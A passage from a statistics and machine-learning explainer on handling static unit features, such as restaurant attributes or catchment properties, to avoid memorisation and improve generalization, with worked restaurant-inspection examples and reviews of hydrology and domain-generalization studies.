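| Restaurant B | 1, 3, 5 | 72, 68, 64 | −2, 0, 2 | 4, 0, −4 |

A line fitted to the six original scores rises by about 1.7 points per complaint, because the better restaurant happens to get more complaints. After the subtraction, the scores fall by 2 points per complaint at both restaurants.

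If restaurant A gets 10 complaints next quarter, 4 above its average of 6, the model predicts a score of 78, which is 8 points below its average of 86. Restaurant C has 7 complaints, and the city has never inspected it. The model can predict that two more complaints would lower C's score by 4 points, but it can't predict the score itself, which would be 84 if C's fixed level is like A's and 60 if it is like B's.

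Predicting the change from one inspection to the next cancels the fixed level in the same way. It has a similar weakness, and the change has twice the error variance of a single score if the errors are independent.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, the fixed level usually enters the log-odds, and subtracting averages doesn't cancel it exactly. Comparing restaurants that failed only one of two inspections does. If the log-odds of a fail are $\alpha_i + \beta d_{it}$ and the two results are otherwise independent, the odds that the fail came second are

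$$\frac{P(\text{pass, then fail})}{P(\text{fail, then pass})} = e^{\beta(d_{i2} - d_{i1})}$$

which no longer contains $\alpha_i$. But only restaurants whose result changed contribute. In the first example, that was 60 of the 400.

The subtraction can also reduce bias from selective labelling. If the city was more likely to inspect restaurants with some permanent problem that nobody recorded, that problem is part of $\alpha_i$ and cancels too. A temporary problem that led to inspections, such as an outbreak of vermin, doesn't cancel. The subtraction also doesn't remove a static feature's influence on the effect of a dynamic one. If staff turnover does more harm in small kitchens, the model needs the product of turnover and floor area as an extra feature.

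### Blurring or hiding static features during training

If the city adds fresh random noise to the static features on each pass through the training data, a restaurant's features are never exactly the same twice, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a separate answer for each restaurant. The noise has to be redrawn on every pass, because fixed noise would act like the random integers in the groundwater study and make the restaurants easier to recognise.

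For a linear model with one static feature $s$ and weight $w$, noise $\eta$ with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ changes the expected squared error to

$$E\left[(y - w(s+\eta))^2\right] = (y - ws)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2$$

Adding noise to a static covariate penalizes large weights on it. If the covariate has a standard deviation of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks its weight by only about 1%. The noise has more effect on a network that uses large weights to separate units with nearly identical covariates.

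Hiding features removes more information. Suppose the city replaces a random half of the 12 yes-or-no features with their averages on each pass. The six visible features have only 64 possible combinations, so the share of the 400 restaurants with a unique combination drops from 91% to 0.2%. A feature such as the exact address would still identify a restaurant whenever it was visible.

Both methods are mainly for restaurants without labels. Blurring also hides real effects, and it makes it harder for the classifier to recognise a known restaurant, even though recognising it often gives the right answer.

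### Noisy attributes in a catchment model

*From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) describes CaRT+, a river model trained with this kind of noise. It calculates daily flow from equations for processes such as snowmelt and evaporation. A small network converts each catchment's 21 or 27 attributes into the 35 numbers that the equations need. The network has about 41,000 weights and learns from about 600 catchments in the American data, so it has ample capacity to memorise them. Xia added new noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every standardised attribute at each of 5,000 training steps.

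The table compares CaRT+ with two LSTMs, the type of network most river studies use. One LSTM uses the attributes only to set its input gate. The scores are median NSEs for 2011 to 2019, after the training period. Xia left about a tenth of the catchments in each country out of training.

| | Known: CaRT+ | Known: LSTM | Held out: CaRT+ | Held out: LSTM | Held out: LSTM with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
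| Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| United States | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.674 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.614 | 0.692 | 0.681 |

CaRT+ roughly matched the networks on known catchments. Its lead on held-out British catchments disappeared when the models were compared one catchment at a time (the median difference from the LSTM was −0.002). It was clearly behind both networks in Australia, and behind the network with the gate in the United States.

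Xia retrained CaRT+ without various groups of equations but reports no version trained without noise, so the paper doesn't isolate the effect of the training noise. Comparing CaRT+ with the LSTMs doesn't isolate it either, because they differ in almost everything else.

I would expect the effect to be small.

The held-out American catchments that CaRT+ predicted reasonably well typically lay 1.3 standard deviations from the nearest known catchment. Noise would have to move a catchment more than half that distance to make it look like its neighbour. That is at least 6.5 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1. Noise this small can make the network respond more smoothly to the attributes, but it hardly hides each catchment's identity.

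Xia did vary the noise at prediction time, running the finished model on 32 noisy copies of each catchment's attributes and averaging the predicted flows. These are the American results:

| Noise at prediction | Held-out catchments | Known catchments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.674 | 0.765 |
| 0.1 | 0.673 | 0.768 |
| 0.3 | 0.696 | 0.771 |
| 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| 1.0 | 0.658 | 0.672 |

In Australia, noise of 0.5 raised the score on held-out catchments from 0.614 to 0.708 and lowered the score on known catchments from 0.778 to 0.760. In Britain, it made little difference to held-out catchments and lowered the score on known ones by 0.033. Xia's explanation is that the network is overconfident about catchments whose attributes are weak predictors of how they respond to rain, and averaging over similar catchments corrects for this. For known catchments, the network has already learned the response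 from flow records, so heavy noise only makes its predictions worse.

The best noise level was chosen using the test results, so the gains are somewhat optimistic. Xia recommends choosing the level on catchments held out within the training data. Noise also can't supply missing information. Six of the nine held-out American catchments with negative scores stayed negative at every noise level, apparently because nothing in their attributes shows that most of their rain never reaches the gauge.

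### A separate penalty for static features

A more direct way to limit static features is to penalise their weights, $w_s$, more heavily than those of the dynamic features, $w_d$:

$$\text{total loss} + \lambda_s \lVert w_s \rVert^2 + \lambda_d \lVert w_d \rVert^2$$

With $\lambda_s = 0$ the model can memorise, and with a very large $\lambda_s$ it ignores the static features. The city can try several values and keep the one with the lowest error in grouped validation.

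The right penalty on static features depends on whether the model will score restaurants that have already been inspected or new ones. Suppose hygiene scores have a variance of 80 between restaurants and 20 within them. If a restaurant scored 10 points below the city's average in its only inspection, the best forecast for its next score is 8 points below average, because 80% of the variance comes from lasting differences between restaurants. For an uninspected restaurant with similar static features, the best forecast is the city's average if those features have no effect on hygiene. A penalty weak enough to forecast the first restaurant well also lets the model apply that restaurant's low score to the second, so the city may need a separate model for each purpose.

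One can also restrict where static features enter the model, as the input gate does. On known catchments, *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* found only a small difference between a network with the gate and one that attaches the static features to the weather data. *EvoBench* suggested that the gate helps on unmonitored catchments, but Xia's results don't confirm this, since the gated network's held-out median was slightly higher in the United States and slightly lower in Britain and Australia.

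### The case for keeping every feature

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against dropping features. It tests the popular idea that a model transfers better if it uses only features that cause the outcome. The study uses 16 classification tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting. Each task has separate domains for training and testing, such as different groups of people.

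One study trained about 42,000 models on 16 tasks, using either every feature, a short list of features that almost certainly affect the outcome, or a longer list of those that plausibly do. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features made the short list and 17 the longer one. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were at least as accurate in the new domain as models with either list, within the margin of error. In seven, the models with the short list did little more than predict the most common answer.

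Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features per task. Only a few clearly beat the full set, all in a task about whether students answer a question correctly. Those few all left out the skill that the question tests, which surely affects the answer.

*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its model for intensive-care patients did better on data from outside the training distribution with all variables than with only the causal ones.

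These studies compare causal features with all features, not dynamic features with static ones. The causal features for diabetes include sex and education, which are static for most adults. The results are a reason not to discard useful information, but the studies don't test what happens when a model recognises individual units.

### Where that argument stops

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation for their result. If each domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the best classifier in one is also the best in the rest. In the notation of importance weights, this means

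$$P_{\text{new}}(x, y) = w(x)\,P_{\text{old}}(x, y), \qquad w(x) > 0$$

The weight must depend only on the features, since otherwise the most likely outcome for a given $x$ could change. When there are many cases and relatively few features, standard models come close to the best classifier, so using all the features is sensible.

Neither kind of new restaurant fits this description if the features single out individual restaurants. Most uninspected restaurants then have a combination of feature values that no labelled restaurant has, so there is no overlap and no such weight exists for them. A known restaurant does have a matching combination, but if it has a new manager, the same $x$ now goes with a different risk.

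Having enough features to identify every case isn't harmful in itself. Two of the hospital tasks had 7,491 features, and using all of them still gave the best accuracy. The danger is greatest when a classifier can improve its validation score by recognizing individual cases.

### Replies to Nastl and Hardt

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the result to hidden causes that affect both the features and the outcome and that differ between domains. Extra features help because they partly stand in for these hidden causes. In one of the paper's simulations, a model with a single feature learned a relationship in the wrong direction, like the line through restaurants A and B. Adding summary statistics of that feature for each domain, such as its average, corrected the direction, and adding a feature related to the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

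The same trick works for the two restaurants. Adding each one's average number of complaints, $\bar{d}_i$, gives a formula that fits all six scores:

$$y_{it} = 50 + 6\,\bar{d}_i - 2\,(d_{it} - \bar{d}_i)$$

It also gives a level for restaurant C, because the city can average C's complaints without inspecting it. If C usually gets 5 complaints and now has 7, the predicted score is $50 + 30 - 4 = 76$. Two restaurants are too few to estimate the coefficient of 6 on average complaints reliably, and the average is a static feature that can identify a restaurant. With several hundred restaurants, the city could estimate the coefficient properly and check it on held-out restaurants.

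Other replies question the test. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether each causal feature's relationship with the outcome was stable across domains. For several features it wasn't, so the full models could gain from stable features that aren't causes. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would hurt a model relying on misleading correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a good average in a new domain can hide groups for which the pattern reverses. For the city, one such group might be restaurants that have just changed hands.

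A few labels from the target population could settle the choice. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies linear regression with a large source dataset and $n$ labelled target cases. It proves that a careful method can exploit the best set of features if that set's target error is lower than its rivals' by more than roughly $\log(\text{number of sets})/n$, given enough source data and a limited shift in the features. If the difference is smaller, no method can do so reliably. Ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.05 takes around 20 target labels with the careful method and 400 with cross-validation. If the difference is too small to detect, choosing the wrong set adds little target error.

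### Dropping a feature that decided who was inspected

Removing a static covariate can worsen the bias from selective labelling. Suppose small restaurants fail 30% of the time and large ones 15%, and complaints are equally common in both. Half of the city's restaurants are small, but only 10% of the labelled ones are. Selection therefore depended on size, which is recorded as floor area. A model trained without floor area can't adjust for this, so it estimates an overall risk of $0.1 \times 30\% + 0.9 \times 15\% = 16.5\%$, when the true figure is 22.5%.

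The city can leave floor area out of the classifier and still use it to calculate the importance weights. Weights of 5 for small restaurants and 0.556 for large ones bring the estimate back to 22.5%.

### Choosing by new case and number of units

The choice depends on whether the unit already has labels and on how many different units do, however many rows each one supplies.

| New case | About 100 labelled units or fewer | Several hundred or more |
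|---|---|---|
| Labelled unit at a later time, several labels per unit | Predict the change from the unit's own average | The same, plus products of static and dynamic features if they improve predictions for later dates |
| Labelled unit at a later time, one label per unit | Use dynamic features only, compare with the persistence baseline, and collect second labels | The same, with a few broad static features under a strong penalty |
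| Unit never labelled | Start with dynamic features and add a static one only if it clearly lowers the grouped-validation error | Keep features that describe the unit, drop those that only name it, and try noise, hiding or a penalty |

These studies give only a rough idea of how many units are needed before static features help on unfamiliar ones. The features helped in the study of 531 catchments but not in the study of 108 wells, and the two studies differed in more than size. Keeping all the features is a reasonable default when there are thousands of units and many of them share feature values, as in most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. If grouped validation shows no clear difference between keeping and removing the static features, the city should remove them from any model it will also use to monitor known restaurants, because they make it easier for the model to repeat old results.
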